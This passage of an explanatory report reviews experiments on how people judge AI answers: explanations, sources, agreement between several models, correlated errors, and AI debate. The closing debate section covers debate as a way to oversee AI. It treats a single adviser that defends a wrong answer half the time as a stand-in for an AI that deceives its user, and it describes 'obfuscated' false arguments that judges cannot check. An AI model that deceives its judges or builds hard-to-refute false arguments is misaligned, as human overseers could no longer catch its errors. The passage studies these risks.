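An explanation can still increase the number of correct decisions. In this experiment, people got about 53% right with sources alone and 51% with sources and an explanation. If the assistant had been right 90% of the time, and people had responded to right answers and to wrong answers as they did in the experiment, the figures would have been 69% and 74%. The explanation would improve accuracy once the assistant was right more than about 57% of the time.

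### Why contradictions helped

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one.

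The contradictions helped readers identify wrong answers because none of the 12 explanations for right answers contained one. Readers could also check for them easily, by comparing two statements in the same paragraph without opening a link. In all three cases, the explanation also contained the facts needed to find the right answer. The Brazil explanation, for example, gave the wrong verdict but put the share at just under half.

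However, looking for contradictions would catch only a minority of errors. The other nine explanations for wrong answers were consistent, so an answer with a consistent explanation was right in only 12 of 21 cases. Even when there was a contradiction, about 70% of people accepted the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues did not add the contradictions on purpose, so part of the difference may come from the three questions. The same suspicion would also lead people to reject a right answer with a muddled explanation.

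### When reading the reasons takes longer than the task

Written reasons also raised acceptance of AI answers in a tutoring task. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by crediting effort instead of ability. GPT-4 labelled each response effective or ineffective and was right 80% of the time. Participants saw the label alone, with written reasoning, with the relevant words highlighted in the tutor's response, or with both. The acceptance rates below combine the results for tutors and non-tutors, and the times are averages for each group.

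| Shown with the label | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Discrimination (points) | Seconds per task (tutors, others) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 71% | 12 | 5.9, 6.9 |
| Written reasoning | 86% | 77% | 9 | 10.3, 11.9 |
| Highlighting | 85% | 72% | 13 | 11.1, 12.6 |
| Both | 88% | 78% | 10 | 11.9, 12.1 |

Written reasoning significantly raised acceptance of both right and wrong labels. Highlighting had no significant effect on acceptance of either, and neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy. In every version, people did worse than the AI alone.

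People needed about seven seconds to judge a response without any AI, so reading an explanation took longer than doing the task. The cost-benefit account predicts that such explanations won't reduce overreliance, but it doesn't explain why written reasoning increased overreliance. People may have found the reasons persuasive.

Experience made people more sceptical but not much better at spotting errors. With the AI's help, tutors accepted fewer labels than the other participants did, whether the labels were right or wrong. Their discrimination averaged about 12 points, compared with 10 for the others.

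### Evidence without a verdict

An interface can leave out the AI's conclusion to avoid persuading the reader. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini model. Their AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and labelled the sentence accurate or inaccurate. It was right 87.7% of the time, while people working without it averaged 75.1%.

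The researchers ran the AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the agreement between runs as the confidence score for that sentence. On the 280 sentences with a score of 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote among people was right 71.3%. Giving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tested ten ways of helping people judge the sentences they were given. Showing the AI's explanation, label and confidence led to overreliance. Showing only search results and selected quotations helped people when the AI was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. With that help, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. If people handled the same 280 sentences, they must have judged about 85% of them correctly.

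As people gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of assistance that pushed them towards an answer made them less accurate. People also could not correct errors in sentences they never saw. The reported figures imply that about 167 errors remained, about 125 of them in sentences that the AI had judged with higher confidence.

Assistance that doesn't lower people's accuracy when the AI is wrong may still leave them accepting many wrong answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered questions on which an AI had low confidence. One form of assistance raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong. But people who saw the model's outputs adopted its wrong answers more often than not, though many of them would presumably have been wrong without help.

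In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI's verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents that opened in the same window. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only a restatement of the verdict and score. For each claim, people chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

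People used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, a discrimination of about 38 points. The type of explanation made no significant difference, and discrimination ranged from 37 to 39 points across the three groups. Some people found the reasons for uncertainty confusing, perhaps because one explanation used parts of the same sentence as evidence both for and against the verdict.

Warren and colleagues conclude that access to the evidence allowed people to judge the AI well. That is plausible, but everyone in the experiment had the evidence, so there was no comparison group. Participants could also choose "do more research" without penalty, whereas Theta's users had to commit to an answer. The task, as well as the documents, may therefore have contributed to the high discrimination.

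In a small trial before the study, participants often read the documents and ignored the AI when asked whether each claim was true. This was the best sign that the evidence mattered. The researchers then changed the question so that people would pay attention to the AI's verdict. If the evidence is short and the reader can understand it, a verdict may add little.

People can also find evidence persuasive for poor reasons. The documents did not name their sources, and some participants treated statistics as a sign of reliability simply because they were there. A council member might likewise trust a page of accident figures without asking who collected them.

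### How often people open sources

Where an interface puts the evidence seems to matter a lot. In the fact-checking experiment, 64% of people opened both documents for every claim, and only three of the 208 opened none. People were more likely to open everything without a real explanation (83%) than with one (55% or 57%), so an explanation can lead people to skip some of the evidence it is meant to support.

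Links to other websites attract less attention. Theta's users opened at least one link for 26% of the answers that had links, and 189 of the 308 users never opened any. Warren and colleagues report a rate of about 7% for the earlier hedging experiment, even though the questions were medical. Rates were higher in the experiment that compared ways of showing uncertainty.

The browsing records that Yazan and colleagues collected are closer to ordinary use, because people could visit any website. Their chatbot was instructed to always provide links, but those links made up only 1% of the pages people visited, not counting AI tools. People who wanted to check an answer evidently preferred to find their own pages. All of these figures come from paid experiments, so people using an assistant at home may behave differently.

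Opening a source helps only if the source bears on the claim. Even when Theta's answer was wrong, its links led to real and mostly accurate pages, which often contradicted the error. Kim and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation which found that AI search engines often gave inaccurate citations and made statements that their sources did not support, and a case study in which ChatGPT invented medical references. Models have improved since then, but Yazan and colleagues still got some dead links from GPT-4.1 and had to generate new answers until all the links worked.

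A link to a real page that doesn't support the claim does more harm than a dead link. Readers notice a dead link when they click on it, but they may have to read all of a real page to find out that it doesn't support the claim. In the council member's case, that would turn a two-minute check into a 15-minute one, and she would do better to accept the figure without checking it.

### If only a few readers check

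A few careful readers can protect the other readers of a published article, but an answer in a private chat usually has only one reader. If 50 people read an article and each has a 7% chance of opening the source, the chance that at least one does is $1-0.93^{50}$, or about 97%. Whoever finds an error can then report it, and a correction helps every later reader. In a chat with one reader, the chance stays at 7%, and anyone who finds an error normally corrects it only for themselves.

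Citations could still deter errors if users reported the errors they found and developers lost something by ignoring the reports. Many people may receive the same false claim, so a developer who pooled their reports could correct it for everyone. But citations alone don't get users to report errors or penalize developers who ignore the reports, and none of these experiments tested a system that does.

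The behavior of Theta's users gives some support to the reply. Averaged over answers with and without explanations, sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 80.5% to 72.5%, although people opened a link for only a quarter of those answers. They accepted 63% of wrong answers when they opened a link and 76% when they didn't, which was still slightly below the 80.5% without links. The web addresses may have given some people a clue, but because people chose whether to click, the comparison can't show what effect the links had.

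Unopened links can also make people more confident. Several participants said the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised people's average confidence in their final answers from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, and most of those final answers were wrong. Irrelevant or invented links could have had the same effect on people who didn't open them, and people who did would have found nothing to correct the error.

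If readers might not click through to a source, a designer can show the relevant passage next to the claim, much as the fact-checking experiment did with its documents. The council member would then see the street's accident records beside the figure of 31 and could count the injuries herself. The software would still have to find the right records, and she would need to see the street's name and the dates to check that it had found them.

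## Showing where several AI answers disagree

A reviewer who can't check an AI answer against the source records can still compare it with another assistant's answer. If the two contradict each other on a factual claim, at least one is wrong, and the reviewer knows which claim to check. If they agree, the reviewer will probably feel more confident, but how much more confidence is justified depends on how likely the two assistants are to make the same mistake. Language models often do, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In experiments, people followed AIs more often when the AIs agreed, whether the advice was right or wrong. A separate second opinion led participants to reject more wrong advice, but also more correct advice.

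### What agreement is worth

Suppose she asks three assistants whether a lower speed limit will push traffic onto the side streets, and each gets 70% of such yes-or-no questions right. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 34.3% of questions ($0.7^3$) and wrong on 2.7% ($0.3^3$). They agree on 37% of questions, and when they agree they are right about 93% of the time (34.3 out of 37).

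If the three assistants always give the same answer, perhaps because one model runs under three brand names, they are right 70% of the time and the extra answers add nothing. Real assistants fall somewhere between these extremes, so the table includes an invented case in which the three copy one another on half of the questions.

| How the three assistants answer | Share of questions on which all agree | Right when all agree | Right when two outvote one |
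|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 37% | 93% | 70% |
| Alike on half the questions, independently on the rest | 69% | 76% | 70% |
| Always alike | 100% | 70% | never happens |

When assistants copy each other on half of the questions, about three quarters of the benefit of their agreement is lost. Copying also makes agreement more common, so if a reader's assistants rarely disagree, she may have less reason to trust them when they agree, unless her questions are easy.

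The last column is less intuitive. When two assistants outvote one, the majority has the same 70% chance of being right as a single assistant, because the dissenter cancels out one of the other votes. In general, if $K$ independent advisers are each right with probability $p$, and $q = 1-p$, a majority that is ahead by $d$ votes is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+(q/p)^d}.$$

Only the margin of votes matters, so a three-to-two majority is no stronger evidence than a two-to-one majority, even though more advisers are on the winning side.

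Agreement is stronger evidence that an answer is right when a question has several possible answers, as long as the assistants make different mistakes. If there are four options and errors are spread evenly over the three wrong ones, all three assistants would pick the same wrong answer only 0.3% of the time, and a unanimous answer would be right 99% of the time.

### Why a reliable panel often looks divided

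Adding advisers makes the majority more reliable, but it also makes disagreement more likely. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, work out how much more likely. The theorem in the title dates from 1785 and concerns the reliability of the majority. They add the reader's side of it, which they call visible dissent: the chance that at least two advisers end up on each side of a yes-or-no question. For $K$ independent advisers it is

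$$P_{\text{vis}} = 1 - q^{K-1}(Kp+q) - p^{K-1}(Kq+p).$$

The formula subtracts from 1 the probability that the panel looks united, with at most one dissenter. The term $q^{K-1}(Kp+q)$ is the probability that at most one adviser is right, and $p^{K-1}(Kq+p)$ is the probability that at most one is wrong. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the first term is practically zero and the second is $0.9^{19} \times 2.9$, or about 0.39. A reader therefore sees two or more dissenters about 61% of the time, although the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time. Each adviser has a 10% chance of being wrong, so the reader should expect two dissenters on average.

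This definition doesn't count a lone dissenter, because one assistant's mistake can produce that result, so it can't be used for a panel of three. For small panels, the chance of any disagreement, $1-p^K-q^K$, is more useful. Three independent assistants with 90% accuracy would disagree on 27% of yes-or-no questions, so someone who treats each disagreement as a sign that the assistants are unreliable would misjudge a very good panel.

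When each adviser is less than 80% accurate, a large enough panel is more likely to look divided than to have a correct majority. This takes at least 14 advisers at 70% accuracy and at least six at 60%, and it never happens at 80% or above. Few people will consult 14 assistants, though, and a divided panel can still have a correct majority.

The margin is more useful in practice. When 14 advisers with 70% accuracy vote, the majority is right about 94% of the time on average, but only 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 vote. A reader is therefore right to trust a narrow majority less. She would be underrelying on the 8–6 majority only if she put its chance of being right well below 84.5%.

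Disagreement also can't reveal a question that most models get wrong. The formula gives the same result if $p$ and $q$ are swapped, so advisers who are right only 10% of the time on a trick question would look as divided as advisers who are right 90% of the time, and a bigger majority for the wrong answer would be more misleading.

### How often models make the same mistake

When two models both get a question wrong, the reader sees a disagreement only if their wrong answers differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the wrong answers match. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In another set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, the figure was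 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but only by about two percentage points in the smaller set of models and seven in the larger. More accurate models also shared wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

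Errors in the answer keys may explain some of this. If a key lists the wrong option, accurate models will all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer, and such questions will make up a larger share of a good model's errors than of a poor one's. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, to people as well as to models. Neither explanation would help a reader when three assistants all recommend the same tempting wrong answer.

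Newer models also tend to give the same wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, 305 multiple-choice questions to answer without web access. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

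Majority voting would help a user who picks an assistant without knowing its record in Colombian law, because the 15 models averaged about 75% and the vote beat a typical model by almost ten points. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best. The vote still fell far short of the roughly 98% accuracy that a majority of fifteen independent advisers, each 75% accurate, would achieve.

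When all 15 models in this test agreed on an answer, it was right at least 95% of the time, since all 15 were right on 95 questions and all 15 were wrong on only five. But they agreed on fewer than a third of the questions, presumably the easy ones, so agreement would have helped a reader least on the hard questions, where she needed help most.

People often suggest asking a model from a different developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out why this may achieve little. If two models accept shares $e_1$ and $e_2$ of false claims, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

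$$e_1e_2 + \rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}.$$

The product $e_1e_2$ is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest comes from correlation. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. With no correlation, both would accept the same 4% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, the overlap is 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces the overlap only to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to 10% reduces the overlap to 4.2%.

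Those two correlations are real averages for pairs of models from the same family and from different families. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models with probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of probe, and raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Based on the models' written verdicts instead, that share was 13.3%. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. For someone choosing a second assistant, accuracy probably matters more than who made it.

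Adding more models runs into the same limit. Gorbett and colleagues cite Kohli's finding that a panel of nine leading models provided about as much independent information as two votes. In Ding's small follow-up with Claude models, at least the smaller Claude and GPT models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Assistants that search the web can also make the same error because they rely on the same article.

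Software can detect some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave each model a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models label both statements true, they must share an error. If both label the false statement true and the true one false, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error. Models that rarely contradict themselves will mostly make this second kind of error.

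### One adviser, three or five

Readers judge several answers without calculating probabilities, and *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) studied how they do it in an experiment with 348 people in Japan. Each person judged 50 cases of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. People gave their own answer, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and gave a final answer. The AIs were decision trees, a simple kind of statistical model, and each was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases. GPT-4o put the reasons for their answers into sentences.

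Participants were more accurate with advice from three AIs than from one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, average accuracy was 73.7% with three AIs and 70.6% with one. On the dating task, median accuracy was 68% with three and 64% with one, but the typical participant with three AIs still did slightly worse than any of those AIs alone. On the reoffending task, the number of AIs made no significant difference. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

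The effect of unanimity is clearest when a person's first answer differed from that of most of the AIs. The table shows the share of answers that people changed in the groups with three advisers, calculated from the study's averages.

| Task and vote | Changed a wrong answer when the AIs were right | Changed a right answer when the AIs were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Income, 3–0 | 90% | 79% |
| Income, 2–1 | 46% | 40% |
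| Reoffending, 3–0 | 54% | 58% |
| Reoffending, 2–1 | 31% | 25% |
| Dating, 3–0 | 59% | 68% |
| Dating, 2–1 | 37% | 35% |

A single dissenter made people much more likely to keep a right answer, but also less likely to correct a wrong one. In every row the two rates are close, so people who saw a given vote could hardly tell whether the majority was right. The figures are rough because a unanimous panel was seldom wrong, and some people saw few cases where it was.

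A display of votes can still improve discrimination, because unanimous panels are right more often than divided ones. For example, a reader with no other way to spot errors might follow 84% of unanimous verdicts and 44% of divided ones, the overall rates at which people in the income task switched. If her three advisers are independent and 70% accurate, she will follow 62% of correct majority verdicts and 49% of wrong ones, a discrimination of about 12 points. If the advisers copy one another on half the questions, she will follow 72% of correct majority verdicts and 69% of wrong ones. Her discrimination falls to three points, even though she behaves the same way, because the vote is much less informative when advisers copy one another.

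With five AIs, after a 4–1 vote people were more accurate than in their first answers on all three tasks, but after a 3–2 vote they weren't more accurate on any. After a 3–2 vote, they changed only 22% to 31% of their wrong answers when the majority was right, and their confidence fell significantly on two of the tasks.

Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion from too much conflicting information. Some participants said that disagreement confused them, but when asked afterwards whether the AI had confused them, people with five advisers gave about the same ratings as people with one. Participants may also have been fairly reasonable to keep their own view. By the margin formula, a 3–2 vote is no stronger evidence than one adviser's opinion. A single adviser was right 70% of the time and people's first answers were right 64% of the time, a difference small enough to miss easily.

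They also call the pull of a unanimous panel conformity pressure, a term from research on people who go along with a group, but the evidence for pressure is thin. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants rated the AI's pushiness between 1.1 and 1.6 on average, and no higher with five AIs than with one. People who felt more pressure, or thought the AI more intelligent, followed it significantly more often in only three of 18 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about one. Giving the AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone made no difference to accuracy or reliance. Most people probably saw, correctly, that agreement was evidence.

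Another weakness of the comparison between unanimous and divided panels is that the researchers didn't assign the votes at random. The decision trees tended to agree on clearer cases, where people's own answers were also better in some tasks. Part of the difference between 3–0 and 2–1 votes may come from how clear the cases were. Participants also had to identify the details each AI had relied on before they could continue, so they read the advice more closely than most people read a second chatbot's reply.

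### A second opinion beside the AI's advice

Someone with one trusted assistant may want only a second opinion. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments in which people decided whether film reviews were positive or negative. An AI advised them on 20 reviews and was right on 15. In the first experiment, 428 people saw the AI's advice either alone or with a second opinion from another crowd worker. The researchers chose workers who had agreed with the AI on about 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews.

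Second opinions reduced overreliance on the AI but increased underreliance, and accuracy didn't change significantly. People relied less on the AI when the second opinion contradicted it, whether the AI was right or wrong. A second opinion that agreed with the AI didn't make people rely on the AI more. People also took longer over each review when the second opinion often disagreed with the AI.

Overreliance fell by 0.26 to 0.44 standard deviations, while underreliance rose by only 0.14 to 0.22, which suggests that participants did not just become more suspicious of all advice. Estimates from the study's exploratory analysis support this. Without a second opinion, a typical participant accepted about 87% of right advice and 79% of wrong advice, a gap of eight points. When the second opinion disagreed, they accepted between 67% and 73% of right advice and between 49% and 59% of wrong advice,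 and the gap grew to between 12 and 24 points. That was still not enough to produce more correct decisions with an AI that was right three times as often as it was wrong.

Some of the second opinions were also poor. The AI got five of the 20 reviews wrong, so a worker who agreed with it on only six could be right on at most 11, by disagreeing on all five errors and agreeing only where the AI was right. That is 55%, little better than chance. People who gave such opinions much weight were bound to reject a lot of correct advice, and a more accurate second adviser might have helped them more.

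The second experiment, with 516 people, used the same second opinions but told some participants that the opinions came from another AI. The label made no significant difference to reliance. Two of the four groups that saw second opinions were significantly less accurate than people who saw only the AI's advice. Crowd workers had supplied all the opinions, so the experiment tests how people react to the label "another AI" and doesn't show what happens when two real models make the same mistakes.

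In the third experiment, 336 people saw a second opinion only if they clicked a button to request it. Across everyone who had the button, overreliance still fell and underreliance still rose. Among those who used it at least once, overreliance fell without a rise in underreliance, but only when the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. Lu and colleagues compared these users with similar people who had no button, but people who ask for a second opinion may differ from others in ways the matching didn't capture. Showing second opinions only on request is still sensible, because people who ask only when they have doubts will see fewer mistaken objections to right answers.

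### When agreement means nothing

The used-car experiment shows that agreement can be persuasive even when it adds no information. Mishra and colleagues showed all participants a model's overall verdict on the price, and showed half of them the same model's separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications.

| Photo and specification verdicts | Visible to participants | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Discrimination (points) |
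|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | No | 70.8% | 62.5% | 8.3 |
| Agreed | Yes | 80.0% | 75.0% | 5.0 |
| Conflicted | No | 68.8% | 53.8% | 15.0 |
| Conflicted | Yes | 69.4% | 53.3% | 16.1 |

When people could see that the verdicts agreed, they accepted more of the overall advice, both correct and incorrect. Seeing a conflict barely changed people's behavior, although Mishra and colleagues had expected it to make them more cautious.

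The researchers also made agreement uninformative by picking listings so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the other two agreed. Participants didn't know this and never learned which of their answers were right. Outside the experiment, agreement is usually some evidence of a right answer, so giving it weight wasn't foolish. The result shows that people will give weight to uninformative agreement, but it can't show how well they would use informative agreement.

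Conflict made people more cautious in the film-review experiments but not in this one. The overall verdict may explain the difference. Suppose a buyer sees that the photographs suggest a fair price and the specifications suggest a high one, but the system concludes that the price is fair. The buyer may assume that the system has already weighed the conflict. Lu's participants saw two opinions and had to resolve the conflict themselves. No one has tested this explanation, but it is a reason for designers to be careful about putting a combined verdict above a disagreement.

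Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, to avoid falsely reassuring users when they agree. Showing conflicting verdicts had no effect in their experiment, so they acknowledge that the interface would also have to explain what the conflict means. Regular users would soon learn that hidden verdicts agree, and some of the false reassurance would return.

### Several answers from one model

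Several answers can also come from a single model. Software can turn the variation between them into a confidence score or show the answers themselves. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) tested the second approach with 252 people, who read one or more passages that a language model had written in answer to a question. When the passages were inconsistent, people thought the AI was less capable but understood the information better. Their understanding improved more when they read two passages than when they read three.

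This result is encouraging because the inconsistencies seem to have made people read more carefully instead of just putting them off. But a person can understand two conflicting passages perfectly and still not know which to believe. Comparing passages also won't reveal an error that appears in all of them.

People don't always take inconsistency as a bad sign. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), showing several responses at once had no significant effect on how people perceived the system. In interviews, some participants said they compared the responses to check them, and that a single response gave them no way to judge what the system could do. One thought the system was more knowledgeable because its responses differed. People were happier with disagreement when they wanted advice, for which several views may be useful, than when they wanted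 a fact.

Readers can also be shown too many answers. Several participants in *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (2024) expected a large number of responses to be overwhelming. One who routinely looked through hundreds for creative writing still wanted to see only a few at a time. Together with the better results for two passages than for three, and for three advisers than for five, these comments suggest that a reader gets most of the benefit from one or two extra answers.

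### What a comparison screen could show

Some products already show several models' answers side by side. Tsuchiya and Baba give the example of TeamAI, a workspace that sends the same prompt to several models, for tasks such as creative writing and coding. The user has to find any disagreement by reading the answers. If three assistants each write four paragraphs about the speed limit, the council member could easily miss that one estimate is six fewer injuries a year and another is two.

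Most experiments have given people short answers that are easy to compare. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants saw a verdict and a short reason from each AI, and Lu's saw the single word "positive" or "negative" beside each name. Long answers from several models may work less well. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026), people wrote better essays with an AI's help than without it, but those who had both ChatGPT and Claude did no better than those who had one model. One participant found suggestions from two models distracting and felt less sure of the essay's direction. Essays have no right answer, so the study doesn't show whether a second model helps people catch errors.

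A screen could instead show how the models voted. Sasahara and colleagues propose testing three versions: the separate verdicts alone, the verdicts with the margin and an estimate of how likely the majority is to be right, and a single reconciled answer with the full set of verdicts behind it. Each version would explain how much disagreement is normal, because a reader may otherwise take an ordinary 2–1 split as a sign that nobody knows.

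The estimate can't come from formulas that assume models err independently, because real models share errors. Designers would have to check it against questions with known answers, as they would a single model's confidence score, and do so separately for unanimous and divided votes. If three models agree on 80% of such questions and are right on 85% of those, the screen should show 85% when they agree, even if the formula gives 99%. The figure will be least reliable for unusual questions, where a second opinion seems most valuable.

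A reconciled answer is quicker to read, but it brings back the problem of a single finished text. The model that writes it may drop the dissenting view or explain it away in fluent prose, and few readers will open the individual verdicts. Tsuchiya and Baba mention having the AIs debate before the reader sees a summary, but that summary could also hide too much. Sasahara and colleagues sensibly make an exception for serious risks. If two assistants rate a pair of drugs as safe to combine and a third flags a dangerous interaction, the warning should stay in view even though the majority is probably right.

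The framework is also limited to questions with a right answer. Three assistants could all recommend lowering the speed limit because they all put safety ahead of travel time, and a 3–0 vote would make that priority look like a fact. The interface should therefore count votes on claims such as the injury figure and the traffic forecast, but not on the recommendation.

The most useful display for the council member would probably be a short list of the factual claims on which the assistants differ, with each assistant's source. If two assistants predict six fewer injuries and one predicts two fewer, she can see that the injury figure needs checking and open the studies behind both numbers. If all three predict six fewer and cite the same study, the screen should count that as one source.

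## Showing the case for and against an answer

A list of disputed claims shows the council member where to look but not which side to believe. An interface can also set out the arguments, either by criticising an answer or by making the case for each side. In most experiments, people judged claims more accurately after reading a debate between two AIs than after hearing from one AI told to defend a single answer, though the answer it defended was wrong half the time. When researchers compared two-sided explanations with plain source passages, people did about as well with the passages. AI critics help people find errors, but they also object to sound work.

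### Four designs

Suppose the assistant has told the council member that a lower speed limit won't move traffic to nearby streets.

A critic reviews that answer and adds a comment beside the sentence about traffic. It might object that the study behind the claim covered a road with no side streets. The human reviewer sees the original text with this comment and decides whether the objection is sound, and then whether to keep the claim. If the critic finds no fault, it can leave the answer unmarked.

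An AI devil's advocate argues against whichever answer the reviewer chooses. If she says she expects traffic to stay where it is, it gives her the best case that traffic will move. Because it would object to either choice, an objection is not evidence that she is wrong, and only its content can help her.

In a debate, two AIs defend rival answers. One argues that traffic will stay and the other that it will move. They reply to each other, usually for about three rounds, and the reviewer picks the answer that seems better supported.

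Evaluative AI shows a user the evidence for and against each possibility they choose to examine, without recommending an answer. Tim Miller proposed it in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) so that people would rely on evidence instead of recommendations. For example, a user could look at the evidence for and against the possibility that traffic will move, then do the same for the possibility that it will stay. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working version for skin cancer, which shows which evidence in an image supports or contradicts each possible diagnosis.

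### The assumption behind debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate mainly as a way to train AI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AIs answer a question and take turns making statements, a person decides which one wins, and training rewards the winner. After training, users would need to see only the answer. The method works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. In that case, the best way to win is to tell the truth, and a judge can find the right answer without knowing it in advance.

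Suppose a false conclusion rests on 20 steps, one of which is wrong. If an opponent knows which one and points it out, the judge has to check only that step. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes "obfuscated" arguments, in which the opponent can only guess where the false step is. If there is time to check just one step, a guess finds the error 5% of the time. Even when the opponent finds the error, the judge must be able to assess it. A judge who can't follow a dispute about statistics has to choose on other grounds, such as which side sounds more sure.

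A judge can also choose a false answer because it is argued more persuasively. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives the choice between two immigration policies as an example of a question where a compelling lie may win, and where part of the dispute may be about values. Debate also can't lead the judge to the right answer if neither side defends it. If one AI had defended the crocodile on the ship's bow and another the wolf, the judge could only have picked a wrong animal. The experiments below always included a right answer, which avoided this problem.

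### Debates before human judges

The best-known experiment, reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), asked human judges questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo were given the stories and argued for different answers. Software marked each quotation that matched the text, so the judges knew which were genuine. For comparison, in other sessions a single AI adviser argued for the right answer half the time and a wrong one the other half. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) had earlier made the same comparison with both human and AI debaters.

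Later studies chose questions on which people already had beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Participants judged claims on topics such as how well cloth masks work, and could question the AIs, which could cite reference sources. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar subjects, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only gave up research on them. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments, and participants were not supposed to look anything up.

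| Study | Correct with a debate | Correct with a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human debaters | 84% | 74% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, AI debaters | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 70.1% (63.2% before) | 60.0% (61.4% before) |
| Carro and colleagues | 57.6% (41.3% before) | 48.8% (51.3% before) |

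Khan and colleagues' result is the most impressive. People who saw only the question and the two answers got 60% right, and in an earlier study people who could read the stories got 89%. A transcript of at most 900 words brought people close to the accuracy of those who had the whole story, which was typically about 7,000 tokens long. However, the 21 judges were not typical users, because the researchers had trained a group of 30 and kept the best.

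The debaters' skill matters. In the 2023 study, the AI debaters quoted the story less than half as often as the human debaters, which may be why debate had no advantage there. When judges in the 2024 study chose the wrong answer, it was usually because the debater defending the correct one had made a weak case, often with poorly chosen quotations.

In the COVID-19 study, people with mainstream views got 71% right after a debate and 56% after hearing the single adviser. Among sceptics, the gap was under five points and could have been due to chance.

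The 2026 result is weaker than it looks. People chose between two statements, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The debate group started well below that, so some of its improvement may be a drift back towards 50%. Carro and colleagues don't report a direct test of debate against the single adviser for human judges, and the nine-point gap in final accuracy is small enough to be due to chance. But two more groups also read debates before discussing them with others. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, so a modest benefit is likely. The discussions that followed made people more confident but not significantly more accurate.

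The changes of mind in the main debate group are also encouraging, with 21% of people switching from the wrong statement to the right one and only 4% doing the reverse. With the single adviser, 20% switched to the right statement and 23% to the wrong one, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

### An adviser that is wrong half the time

An adviser that is wrong half the time is a reasonable stand-in for an AI that might be deceiving its user. But few people would keep using an assistant that bad, and comparing debate with it makes debate look better than a comparison with an ordinary assistant would.

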